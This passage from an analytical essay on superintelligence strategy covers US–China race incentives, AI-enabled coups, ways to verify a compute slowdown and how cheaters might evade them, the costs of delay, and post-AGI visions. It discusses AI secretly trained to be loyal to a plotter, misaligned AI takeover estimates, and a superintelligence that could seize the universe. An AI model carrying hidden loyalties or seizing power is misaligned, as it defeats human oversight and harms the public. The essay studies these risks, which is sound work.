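A better objection is that the advantage need not come suddenly. If a country could pull ahead over ten or twenty years, it would have more time to learn to control its AI and to write laws about who commands it. Katzke and Futerman consider this unlikely, because rivals would see the result coming and because gradual advances spread across borders. Sytsma's model gives the objection some support, since reinvestment alone sometimes produces a hundredfold gap, but it supports Katzke and Futerman's doubts more, because such gaps are rare and the follower can often prevent them.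 The objection also weakens the case for a crash programme, since a country that expects to pull ahead slowly has little need for one.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, as Root does in his simplest game. The difference is in how a country ranks the four outcomes, and the exact numbers don't matter:

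| Whose ranking | Both hold back | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Supporters of racing, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

In both rows, a country should race if its rival does. Whether it should also race if its rival holds back depends on how much the winner gains, so the answer differs between the rows.

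*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes a model that lets us work out how large the prize would have to be. The country that wins gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. If either country loses control, both get −C. A country that pauses takes no risk, while one that races has an 85% chance of keeping control if it wins.

Suppose that the two countries are equally capable and that racing while the rival pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 90% (the 90% is invented). If both pause, each has an expected payoff of 1 − 0.5W. If only one races, its expected payoff is 0.865 − 0.1W − 0.135C. Racing alone is therefore worthwhile only if W exceeds 0.34 × (1 + C). If losing control is as bad as winning is good (C = 1), W must exceed about 0.68. If losing control is twice as bad (C = 2), racing alone isn't worthwhile even when the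 loser loses everything.

If its rival races, a country should race too unless W is below about 0.09 when C is 1, or 0.13 when C is 2. So with C at 1, the countries have no reason to race if the prize is very small, face a trust dilemma if it is medium-sized, and face a prisoner's dilemma if it is very large. Because their incentives depend on the size of the prize, there is good reason not to exaggerate it.

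Even in a trust dilemma, a country that wants only to survive may race if it distrusts its rival. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, America thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it, which America considers as bad as losing control. So America builds it. An agreement that reduced the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more generally that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but that a country's own choices affect whether its opponent races.

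### Who would hold the power

Supporters of an American lead usually want superintelligence in order to protect democracy. Katzke and Futerman reply that winning the race could end democracy in America too, because a company, a project leader or a few security officials could use the AI to stage a coup.

Aschenbrenner's point that a dictator with a robot army wouldn't need loyal soldiers also applies to coups. Suppose a plotter needs ten commanders, and each has an independent 50% chance of agreeing. The chance that all ten agree is about 0.1%. If AI can replace eight of them, the chance rises to 25%. Someone who secretly trained the AI to be loyal to them might not need an official position, since they could wait to act until the government and army depended on it.

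One safeguard is to train the AI to refuse illegal orders. Katzke and Futerman compare this to soldiers who do the same, and say the AI would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. This should work well against a plainly illegal order, such as one to arrest Congress. Refusal is harder to get right when people disagree about the law. If a president declares an emergency and a court rules the declaration invalid, the AI has to decide whom to obey, and its decision might settle the dispute.

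Whoever controls the AI's training could also remove the refusal, so the training needs protection as well as the finished AI. A law could require several independent people to approve any change to the AI's principles, and outside auditors could search for hidden loyalties. Courts and legislators could have equally capable AI, so that the executive isn't the only branch with expert help. Publishing the AI's principles would let the public see whom it is supposed to obey, though only an audit could show whether it does.

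All this takes time and openness, but developers in a race gain from speed and secrecy. Measures that keep Chinese spies out of a project can also keep out judges and journalists. Katzke and Futerman think democracy is unlikely to survive a superintelligence built this way. They also doubt that any constitution could restrain so much power. If none could, the best citizens could hope for would be a kind despot.

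That may be too pessimistic about secret projects. Congressional committees already oversee secret intelligence programmes, and they could demand the same access to a superintelligence project. But they would need the expertise to understand what they saw and the authority to stop the project, and they would have to get both before the AI was powerful enough to help someone ignore them.

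## Whether a slowdown could be verified and what delay would cost

In a trust dilemma, an agreement to slow down or stop depends on each country being able to check that the other is keeping it. Even if neither country cheats, people will die during the delay from diseases that a superintelligence might have cured.

### What inspectors would have to find

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check whether a country's data centres did the work it declared and whether the resulting models meet the agreed rules. They also have to look for undeclared activity, which could be secret work in a known data centre or a whole secret data centre.

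A government that wants to cheat needs only one way to avoid detection, so a verification system is about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a false report from a known data centre but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the government will hide one.

The size of the projects that verifiers must be able to find depends on the limit. At full speed, 5,000 H100 chips would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days but would need more than six years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷. Baker and colleagues only try to cover projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Their methods might therefore be good enough to enforce Aguirre's limit but miss many of the training runs that MIRI wants to ban.

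Progress in algorithms is much harder to detect. Researchers can test some ideas on a few chips and carry the results away in their heads. Each improvement also makes hidden chips more dangerous. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could keep any particular capability out of reach forever. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced AI, so that governments could prepare defences before new abilities spread.

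### Counting chips

The MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, each of which might look ordinary. A register would track every AI chip from manufacture to destruction, and inspectors would visit random samples to check that the chips were where their owners said.

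Tracing should work well for new chips, because only a few companies have much computing power, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes. Older chips are harder to trace. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the Chinese trading firm High-Flyer, which later founded DeepSeek, reportedly had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by mid-2022. Inspectors would have to use old sales records to find chips like these, and smuggled chips may have no accurate records.

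To check a register of chips, inspectors also need access to the chips themselves. When America allowed sales of H200 chips to China, it required the chips to pass through an American laboratory first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that the strictness of such rules matters less than whether anyone can audit the chips once they are in China. An agreement could give inspectors that access, which export controls imposed by one side can't.

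Countries can monitor each other with satellites and spies without permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls such methods national technical means, a term from nuclear arms control. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, or perhaps twice that with its share of the cooling and other equipment. A site with 100,000 of them would need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small power station produces, and satellites could probably spot its construction. A site with 5,000 would need only about 7 megawatts, less than some factories use.

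Electricity records can miss large sites too. Some data centres generate their own power before they connect to the grid. Stargate Abilene, for example, starts with gas, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. *AI 2040* considers a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a useful supplement but wouldn't rely on them alone.

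### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres immediately. They could count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. But they couldn't tell from a count whether a company was using the chips to answer customers' questions or to train a new model.

One solution is to slow the connections between groups of chips, which Scher and Thiergart think governments could do with minor changes to existing technology. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge updates, while chips that run a chatbot mostly send text. If a model has a trillion parameters and an update takes one byte for each, sending one update at 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours. But developers keep finding ways to train with less communication, which would make slower connections less effective, and nobody knows how far they can go.

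Inspectors could also record the data that passes between chips and check a small part of it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the company first commits to a record of its work, so it can't change the record later. Inspectors then pick pieces at random and examine them on computers with no outside connection. If 1% of the recorded pieces are false, checking 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, but if 0.1% are false, the chance is 26%.

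These checks expose the company's code and models to the inspectors' computers. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting country supply and guard the computers while the host controls everything that leaves the building, which might be only a "pass" or "fail". Another problem is that a company might be able to fake a record that looks right when inspectors repeat only parts of the work.

Power meters could help inspectors find work that a company left out of its record. If chips use more electricity than the declared work needs, or the work takes suspiciously long, the company may be using some of the chips for something else. But inspectors have to know how efficiently the work could have run, and a company could pretend its software is less efficient than it is.

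A chip with secure software could also sign a record of every program it ran, which would be more precise than any outside measurement. Its reply to a signal from a known server could show roughly where it is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be less than 300 kilometres away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using location checks to show that exported chips haven't gone to forbidden buyers.

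But a government would have to trust chips that its rival had designed, made or housed. Security features on chips have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had been certified to a high security level. Intel reported that 55 flaws were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Replacing four million H100s with safer chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. A foreign inspector who could switch off chips could also use that power as a weapon, so Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

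Adding separate devices to existing data centres would be much cheaper. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost for Plan A at under $10 billion, plus 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on in less than two years, but say most verification methods need years of research.

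Some of that work has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes tools the company is building, but says the company needs governments and AI companies to decide which claims they most want to check. IFP, an American think tank, wants the United States to prepare verification measures with China through their new AI dialogue. If the governments don't start preparing until they want an agreement, they may have to begin with inspectors, cameras and espionage.

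### People who might talk

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and they can reveal secret research into algorithms as well as secret chips. Baker and colleagues consider them the methods closest to being ready. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Suppose each person in a secret project has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person does so that year is 92% with 500 people and 22% with 50. These chances are probably too high for a country that punishes whistleblowers' families, and if AI did most of the research, fewer people would need to know about the project.

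Better lie detectors could make interviews more useful. Larsen would like to speed up work on them and on AI that can audit a project without revealing its secrets. But a government could also use a reliable lie detector on its political opponents.

### How far a secret project could get

Plan A assumes that inspectors will miss some chips. In its branch about cheating, a secret project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents. The world has about 200 million at that point and uses about half of them for AI research, so the open projects have about 200 times as much research compute. The AI Futures Project therefore expects a secret project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

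A slow secret project also gives inspectors more time to find it. A 20% chance of detection each year means an 89% chance over ten years. But the estimate of a decade could be badly wrong if the project found much better algorithms. *Additional Research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

Inspectors will also find things that only look like violations. If they tested 1,000 data centres every month, and each test had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, they would get about 12 false alarms a year. Baker and colleagues propose starting with a request for an explanation, then investigating, demanding closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown, and perhaps imposing partial penalties. A real cheat could use these steps to gain time, but it would be worse if governments abandoned an agreement over a faulty power meter.

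### The nuclear precedent

Inspection was a problem for nuclear arms control too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up agreements during the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and spies. Governments later made disarmament visible from a distance. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of weapons being sawn in half where the other side's spy planes could see them.

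New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, went much further. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Every missile had its own identification number, the governments exchanged lists twice a year, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors at a missile base could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the hosts kept covered to hide their design. A chip register with random visits would work similarly, and reporting only "pass" or "fail" would keep sensitive details hidden, as the covers did.

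The comparison fails in some important ways, though. Any warhead over the limit is a violation, but the same AI chip can do legal work one day and illegal work the next. Most AI chips also belong to companies, which have trade secrets to protect, while warheads belong to governments.

Small violations also matter more for AI than for nuclear weapons. If Russia had hidden 1.5% of its permitted number of warheads, it would have had about 23 extra, and America could still have retaliated. Hiding 1.5% of the world's AI chips could be enough to build a superintelligence eventually. Better algorithms could also make those chips effectively three times as powerful each year, whereas warheads don't improve this way.

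In one respect, an AI slowdown would be easier to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. A country can keep hidden warheads for decades, but a secret AI project needs new chips to keep up, and only a few factories can make the best ones.

New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Inspectors still knew how to count warheads, but the two governments no longer wanted to cooperate. This gives some support to Ferguson's wish to ease the rivalry between America and China, because verification can help only if both governments want an agreement.

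Mazarr's objection to MAIM is that rivals can't see each other's progress well enough. Inspections would partly answer this objection, but only as long as both governments let the inspectors in.

### What a year of delay has to achieve

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reports that about 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world population of 8.2 billion. Suppose that superintelligence would either kill everyone or immediately end all these deaths, and that only people alive today count. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by more than 0.76 percentage points.

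The exact threshold is slightly lower, because some people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the remaining risk is 20%, for example, the threshold is 0.61 points.

It falls much further if superintelligence would prevent only some deaths or if future generations count:

| Assumptions | How much a year's delay must lower the chance of everyone dying |
|---|---|
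| Superintelligence prevents all deaths, and only present lives count | 0.76 points |
| It prevents half of them, and only present lives count | 0.38 points |
| It prevents half of them, and future lives together count nine times as much as present ones | 0.038 points |

The relevant benefit of superintelligence is what it would add to other medicine. If Tool AI could prevent half of the deaths by itself, as its supporters might hope, only the other half would result from a delay.

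Delay has a downside even when future generations are counted, because another disaster could kill everyone during it. If nuclear war and engineered diseases together had a 0.05% chance of killing everyone each year, and superintelligence would remove that danger, the last threshold would rise from 0.038 to about 0.09 percentage points.

The calculation also limits how long a delay is worth accepting. Someone who counts only the lives of people alive today and thinks superintelligence has a 2% chance of killing everyone shouldn't accept a delay of more than about two and a half years, even if waiting removed the risk entirely.

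People who expect a much larger risk should accept a much longer delay. Eli Lifland estimates the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 75% if companies race and 28% under Plan A. If Plan A delays superintelligence by ten years, about 7% of people alive today would die during the wait. If a takeover would kill everyone, a person alive today would have about a 67% chance of surviving both the wait and the arrival of superintelligence under Plan A, compared with 25% in a race. Deaths during the wait should be lower than this, since Scott Alexander expects Plan A's slower AI to cure cancer by 2035. But these estimates come from people who support the plan, and someone who thought a race carried only a 5% risk would reach the opposite conclusion.

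### Bostrom on timing

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a fatal disease. His simplest model assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. Superintelligence might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose yearly risk of death is about 0.07%. People would then live about another 1,400 years on average.

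If launching superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone, and otherwise raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, then launching it raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, x would have to be below 33%.

The 97% figure sounds extreme partly because the model treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year a little less than the one before. If the benefit of a life grows with its length to the power of 0.74, a value he takes from health economics, the limit falls only to about 93%. With a power of 0.1, it would fall to 30%, so the answer depends heavily on how much someone would risk to live for many centuries.

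These figures compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting for safety research, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is short if safety improves very quickly, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when the rate of improvement is between these extremes. If the risk is extremely high and safety research achieves almost nothing, it is best never to launch.

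The timing model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It sets people's chance of dying at a constant 1 in 40 per year, which would mean about 205 million deaths next year, over three times the actual number. The real figure is lower because much of the world's population is young. In the simplest version of the model, if the current risk from superintelligence is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by about 1.9 percentage points. With the actual death rate, 0.5 points would be enough. The error matters less for long delays, since the people alive today will die at higher rates as they age.

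Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest just after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the real system. Progress might be very rapid for the first weeks or months and still fast over the next year. He therefore often favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The length of the pause should depend on test results, and it should be longer if the system keeps failing.

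The second part of this advice resembles Plan A's pause at expert-level AI, while the first part conflicts with MIRI's wish to stop much earlier. The advice is risky in a race, because rivals would gain the most from cheating just when AGI was ready. Bostrom's strategy may therefore need a working verification system before anyone reaches AGI, which could be a reason to go more slowly now.

Bostrom says his calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* covers only part of the question. It leaves out future generations, and his 2003 work found that even very long delays could be best if they count. When one reader worried that people would use the paper to justify acceleration, Bostrom replied in the paper's discussion that he wouldn't endorse the ethical view behind the calculation all things considered, though he thinks it could be one part of a more complex view.

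In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Haggstrom, who is 58, calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. A man his age in a rich country has roughly a 5% chance of dying from ordinary causes by 65, so if AI is more likely than that to kill him by then, he has a selfish reason to want a delay. Someone who is 85 or has a fatal illness might reasonably choose differently. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people would tend to gain most from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off usually favours hurrying.

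*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people should accept a higher risk. Leaders who care mainly about their own survival might therefore launch AGI earlier than would be best for everyone, even if they understood the risk perfectly.

### If a pause collapses

A pause can also make AI more dangerous. Bostrom warns that developers might move their work to less careful countries, or that the work might move into secret military projects under a national security exemption. If governments imposed a pause too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered.

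He also describes an "overhang", in which chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody is allowed to use them to train stronger AI. If each year computing power doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient, then after a three-year pause developers could train a model with 216 times as much effective compute as before. They could skip several generations of AI that people would otherwise have had time to test and get used to.

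Governments could shrink the overhang by limiting chip production and algorithm research, as well as training. But these broader limits would cost more and require inspectors to watch many more people. Governments could also end a pause by gradually raising the limit on training, but that would work only if the agreement lasted long enough.

Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how likely the agreement is to hold. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone if nobody pauses, 10% after a five-year pause that holds, and 30% if the pause collapses after five years and a race follows. If deaths from other causes during the pause didn't matter, the pause would be worth trying if it had more than a 50% chance of holding. If the calculation includes those deaths and considers only people alive today, the pause needs about a 66% chance of holding.

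## Whether the destination must be chosen in advance

A delay would also give people time to decide what they want advanced AI for. Some think this should be settled before anyone builds superintelligence, because otherwise whoever takes control first will decide the future. Others think nobody knows enough to describe a good final state, and would rather secure conditions in which people can keep choosing and correct their mistakes.

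*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a forum post, distinguishes visions of a destination from visions of a generator, a process meant to produce good outcomes without specifying them in advance. A destination vision succeeds only if people reach the destination, while a generator succeeds if people can still change course, even if their world would look strange to us. Someone who wants a particular destination may be willing to close off other options to secure it, which a supporter of a generator would count as failure.

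### Three visions and a missing journey

In a cosmic bargain, humans make a one-time deal with superintelligent AI that lets them keep a limited part of the universe and live well there, while the AI gets the rest. It isn't obvious why an AI that could take everything would agree. People might have some leverage while they can still refuse to release it, or the AI might want a reputation for keeping promises to weaker parties. But to trust the deal, people would have to understand the AI's mind well enough to know that it would keep its word. If they could do that, they could probably build an aligned AI and wouldn't need a bargain.

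Liberal pluralism sets rules for how communities coexist and leaves the destination open. Communities live by different values, and anyone can leave a community they dislike. Nobody may impose a utopia on others, not even a superintelligence that is sure it has found the right values. Somebody has to enforce the right to leave, though, and nobody can leave the enforcer's jurisdiction. States already have this role, but digital minds would make it harder. A community could create minds that never want to leave, however badly it treats them, so the enforcer would also have to regulate what kinds of minds people may create.

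A third proposal is to have AI work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. In AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, one powerful system looks for wishes that humanity would share. It acts only where agreement is strong, and if it finds none, it is supposed to stop in a way that everyone can see. Yudkowsky means this to begin a process rather than compute a final answer. Still, whoever writes the starting instructions has enormous influence, and it would be hard to check whether the AI's conclusions were really what people would have wanted.

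According to the post, people often disagree about these visions because they disagree about the underlying assumptions. For example, if attack is much easier than defence, a world with many independent powers may not last, so a single benevolent authority looks better. If a good enough reasoner could discover moral truths, letting one AI look for them makes more sense.

Most of the visions say little about how to get there. The most dangerous period may come when AI can already do AI research but people don't yet have reliable ways to make and enforce agreements. Even if everyone is about to become rich, people could compete one last time for position. Plan A is unusual because it is mostly about this period. The heads of AI companies usually talk about curing diseases and cheap energy. Nearly every vision includes these benefits, but they don't determine who would be in charge.

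### MacAskill's way station

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, argues against aiming for any fixed utopia. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, he said that philosophers' utopias soon look dystopian. Making today's best guess permanent would lock in its mistakes. But fixing only obvious problems, one at a time, could miss a threat that leaves no second chance. He therefore proposes aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society can steer itself towards something truly good.

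He compares this to the convention that wrote the US Constitution, which settled how Americans would make decisions and left many of the decisions to them. The comparison also shows that a process can preserve an injustice for a long time if it excludes the people it harms. The Constitution protected slavery, enslaved people had no say in it, and ending slavery took a civil war.

MacAskill's main worry is lock-in, in which an arrangement of power or values becomes practically impossible to reverse. Rulers die and laws need people to enforce them, but AGI could enforce a commitment indefinitely. Lock-in might also come from being first to claim resources. A country or company that seized resources in space could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them, because the sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Lock-in might also happen without anyone choosing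 it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes work by Tianyi Alex Qiu of Peking University on how AI's output influences what people produce in self-reinforcing ways, which could entrench particular values.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests several ways to keep options open:

- Prevent autocracy: require AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and get military AI from several suppliers.
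- Make new institutions temporary: let major laws and agreements expire, perhaps after 20 years, unless people renew them.
- Delay claims on space: restrict the use of its resources until countries have agreed on how to share them.
- Slow the intelligence explosion: keep humans involved in AI research, test any AI used to develop AI, or limit how many chips and power stations countries build each year.

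He warns that he hasn't examined these ideas in depth and that many may turn out to be misguided or even harmful.

Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, is a precedent for the suggestion about temporary institutions. Countries set it up under interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones after five years. Knowing that the first terms would not last helped persuade other countries to join the United States.

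But expiry dates can also remove protections. If a ban on AI that helps with coups has a 90% chance of renewal every 20 years, it has only a 59% chance of surviving five renewals. MacAskill also wants America to promise credibly that it will share the benefits of superintelligence and respect China's sovereignty, but a promise that expires would do little to reassure China. He finds temporary rules most compelling for questions people don't yet know the right answer to, such as what rights AI should have. That seems sensible, but it means deciding now which protections should be permanent, and therefore choosing part of the destination in advance.

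A way station also has to be safe enough to stay in. Making it safe might require people to first make some of the irreversible decisions they hoped to postpone, such as who governs the world, who may settle space and how anyone may use AI.

### Ammann's coalitions

Ammann's sketch of a good transition describes the route in more detail. She assumes AI improves gradually and that, for at least a few more years, nobody can dominate everyone else. During that time, people and AI systems form coalitions that get better at finding deals that benefit someone without making anyone worse off.

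Many such deals fail today because they cost too much to arrange. For example, pollution from a factory might cost each of 10,000 residents $20 a year, or $200,000 in total, and the factory could prevent it for $100,000 a year. If it costs $15 per resident to establish the facts, negotiate and check that the factory complies, the total is $250,000, which is more than the harm, so the deal isn't worth making. If AI representatives do all this for $1 per resident, the total is $110,000 and everyone can gain.

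Ammann thinks that to make this work on a large scale, people need to build better ways to find out what is true, work out what they want, bargain, and check that others keep their promises. A coalition that has these can invest part of its gains in resilience, such as secure software and early detection of new diseases, which makes it a less attractive target. It can spend the rest on the things that make life worth living, and this prosperity gives others more reason to join.

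Trade can leave large inequalities. Ammann imagines that Alice starts with twice as much as Bob and that both double their wealth every year, so Bob always has what Alice had a year earlier. That may be acceptable, but the one-year gap lasts only if both grow at the same rate. If Bob's wealth doubles only every two years, Alice is 64 times as rich as he is after ten years, and he doesn't reach the wealth she had then until year 22.

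Cooperation also has to be worthwhile for powerful AI. Ammann relies partly on alignment, but she also expects large gains from trade and thinks that in a vast universe it may take fewer resources to expand elsewhere than to fight. Whether cooperation is worthwhile depends on the AI's preferences. Two AIs might each have 50 units of resources and an even chance of winning a war that would leave the winner with 100 and the loser with 1. An AI that values every unit equally would fight, because the average result is 50.5 units, slightly more than the 50 it has. An AI that values each doubling equally would keep the peace if it could be sure of more than 10 units. MacAskill wants developers to train AI to be risk-averse, so that it would prefer a modest, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world.

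Ammann wants to keep humanity from losing its ability to steer its future, whether through capture or through competition. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two similar dangers. AGI could give governments despotic powers of surveillance and control, or it could make them lose legitimacy and power to private groups that have AGI.

The coalitions offer some protection against capture because attacking them takes a lot of resources. But Ammann accepts that they would fail against anyone with a decisive strategic advantage, and that her story may not help much if AI improves very suddenly. In Sytsma's model, a country that fell behind during an intelligence explosion could seldom stop the leader from pulling away. A successful coalition could also itself become a threat, since Ammann's description of capture covers tightly connected coalitions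 as well as single actors. If hers grew so rich and secure that staying outside was no longer viable, joining would not be much of a choice. The coalition would need rules to protect outsiders and members who want to leave, as in liberal pluralism.

To survive competition, the coalition has to keep up with rivals who care only about growth. Suppose rivals reinvest everything and grow by 10% a year, while cooperation would let the coalition grow by 15% if it also reinvested everything. It can then spend up to a third of its income on other things without falling behind. If cooperation raised its growth only to 11%, it could spend just 9%. The sketch therefore depends on how much cooperation would add to growth, which nobody knows yet.

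Ammann argues that competition may favour many of the values people fear losing, because honesty and respect make it easier to cooperate. This is plausible for values that help a coalition work, but less so for looking after people who have nothing to trade, which might be most people if AI does nearly all the work. Gradual disempowerment could then happen inside the coalition as well as outside it. Some AIs might keep people around out of sentiment, or to show other AIs that they can be trusted, but these are untested hopes.

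### Whether kind states can compete

Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy posed the general question in a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He gave a shorter version at a workshop that month, where, according to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, he asked whether anyone could compete with "locusts", who use all their resources to copy themselves as fast as possible. One hopeful answer is that people with good values can copy whatever works for those with bad ones. They could reinvest everything for now and enjoy the results later. But some values rule out certain methods, and if the competition never ends, they would never get to enjoy the results. Beren Millidge took up the related question of how human values might survive among many competing AIs in a December talk, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*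 (2026).

Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented joint work with Allan Dafoe at the July workshop that applied the worry to governments. Schaeffer (2025) recorded the argument in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. A country's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes with other countries, so competition selects among institutions. If a new technology gives an advantage to institutions that treat people badly, those institutions will spread, even if the technology itself seems harmless.

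Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. Its conclusion follows if competition is strong enough, but the argument doesn't establish how strong competition is. Weakness now rarely causes a country to disappear, and countries with healthy, educated citizens have often competed well. AGI could make such citizens less of an advantage, because a government with capable machines would need them less.

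The next speaker, Liam Patell of GovAI, disagreed. He used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones get copied, to argue that if only two states compete, there is an equilibrium in which both preserve their citizens' welfare.

A simple example, which isn't Patell's model, shows how that could happen. A government that cuts its citizens' welfare to build up its army gains an advantage worth 10, but after a year its rival does the same and the advantage disappears. From then on, the government loses 2 a year to unrest and bad schools. Cutting welfare is worthwhile only if the government cares about fewer than five of those later years. If AI reduces the yearly loss to 0.5, because the government no longer needs educated workers and can easily suppress unrest, that threshold rises to 20 years.

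More states could make the equilibrium harder to maintain. If each state has a 5% chance per decade of getting a government that ignores the long-term cost, the chance that all of them avoid this for a decade is 90% with two states but only 36% with 20. One harsh state might be enough to make the others follow. Two states could also get stuck in a worse equilibrium even if a good one exists. Patell's result is therefore a good answer to the claim that competition always erodes welfare, but only limited reassurance about a world where many states, companies and AI systems compete.

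The workshop's organiser, David Duvenaud, concluded that nobody had proposed an especially plausible path on which people's interests survive AGI. The best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". Ammann, who helped organise the workshop, published her sketch later, so his conclusion doesn't cover it.

### Who gets to design the future

For now, companies do much of the design work, and only a few people within each leading company decide on an AI's character. MacAskill compares that character to the personality of the world's future workforce, including the advisers of presidents and the systems that run armies. He would like AI to have broad concern for others without promoting one moral view. Wiblin told him that many people find it creepy to imagine an assistant that weighs their requests against its own plan to improve them, especially if its makers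 have values they don't share. Nobody elected those makers, and customers can choose only among the characters on offer.

A government would have a better claim to represent the public but would be more dangerous if it went wrong. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill argues that whoever builds superintelligence might turn into something like a world government, because they would decide whom the AI obeys. He prefers a coalition of democracies to a purely American project. If each of five countries had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, there would be a 0.03% chance that all of them did and a 6% chance that most did. But their risks are connected, since the same AI could help would-be autocrats in all five. One country might also own most of the chips. MacAskill sees a huge tension between such a project and his wish to spread power widely, and most of the world's people would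 have no vote in it.

The public's answer depends on the question, even though asking people directly seems fairest. Governments can learn from the large majorities Aguirre cites that people want to slow down, but not which future they want. Imagine a survey with three options: never build superintelligence, build it later under international control, or let companies build it soon. Suppose 40% of people rank the options in that order, 35% rank them in the reverse order, and 25% put international control first and companies second. If the survey asks only for first choices, never building it wins with 40% and international control comes last with 25%. Yet 60% prefer international control to never building superintelligence, and 65% prefer international control to letting companies build it soon.

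Elections that count only first choices have the same fault, which is one reason MacAskill wants better voting methods before people make decisions this large. AI could also help voters understand the options and express more detailed preferences, though it might nudge them towards its makers' views. Surveys can't include people who aren't born yet, or settle whether digital minds should count.

Any design also reflects the values of whoever wrote it. The post that maps these visions acknowledges that they come almost entirely from AI safety, effective altruism and related circles, and from analytic philosophy. It leaves out visions in which humans willingly hand the future to AI successors, because people disagree about whether those are positive. Generators have the same problem. A rule that nothing may become permanent would itself have to be permanent to work, and someone who believes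 that everyone should live under one religion's laws would lose under liberal pluralism, just as a liberal would lose under those laws.

The post's writer, who favours liberal pluralism, suggests as a partial way out that the basic rules could work like a constitution, which people can amend only with broad agreement. Mistakes under such rules are easier to correct than mistakes in a fixed utopia, and if people wait too long before spreading their values through the universe, they lose only time. By Bostrom's calculation, though, lost time can also mean lost lives. The case for waiting is still strong as long as people can change course later, which requires power to remain spread out. The writer doubts that it would if attack were much easier than defence. Centralisation might then be inevitable, and the best hope would be that whoever ended up in charge had good values and could still be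 corrected.
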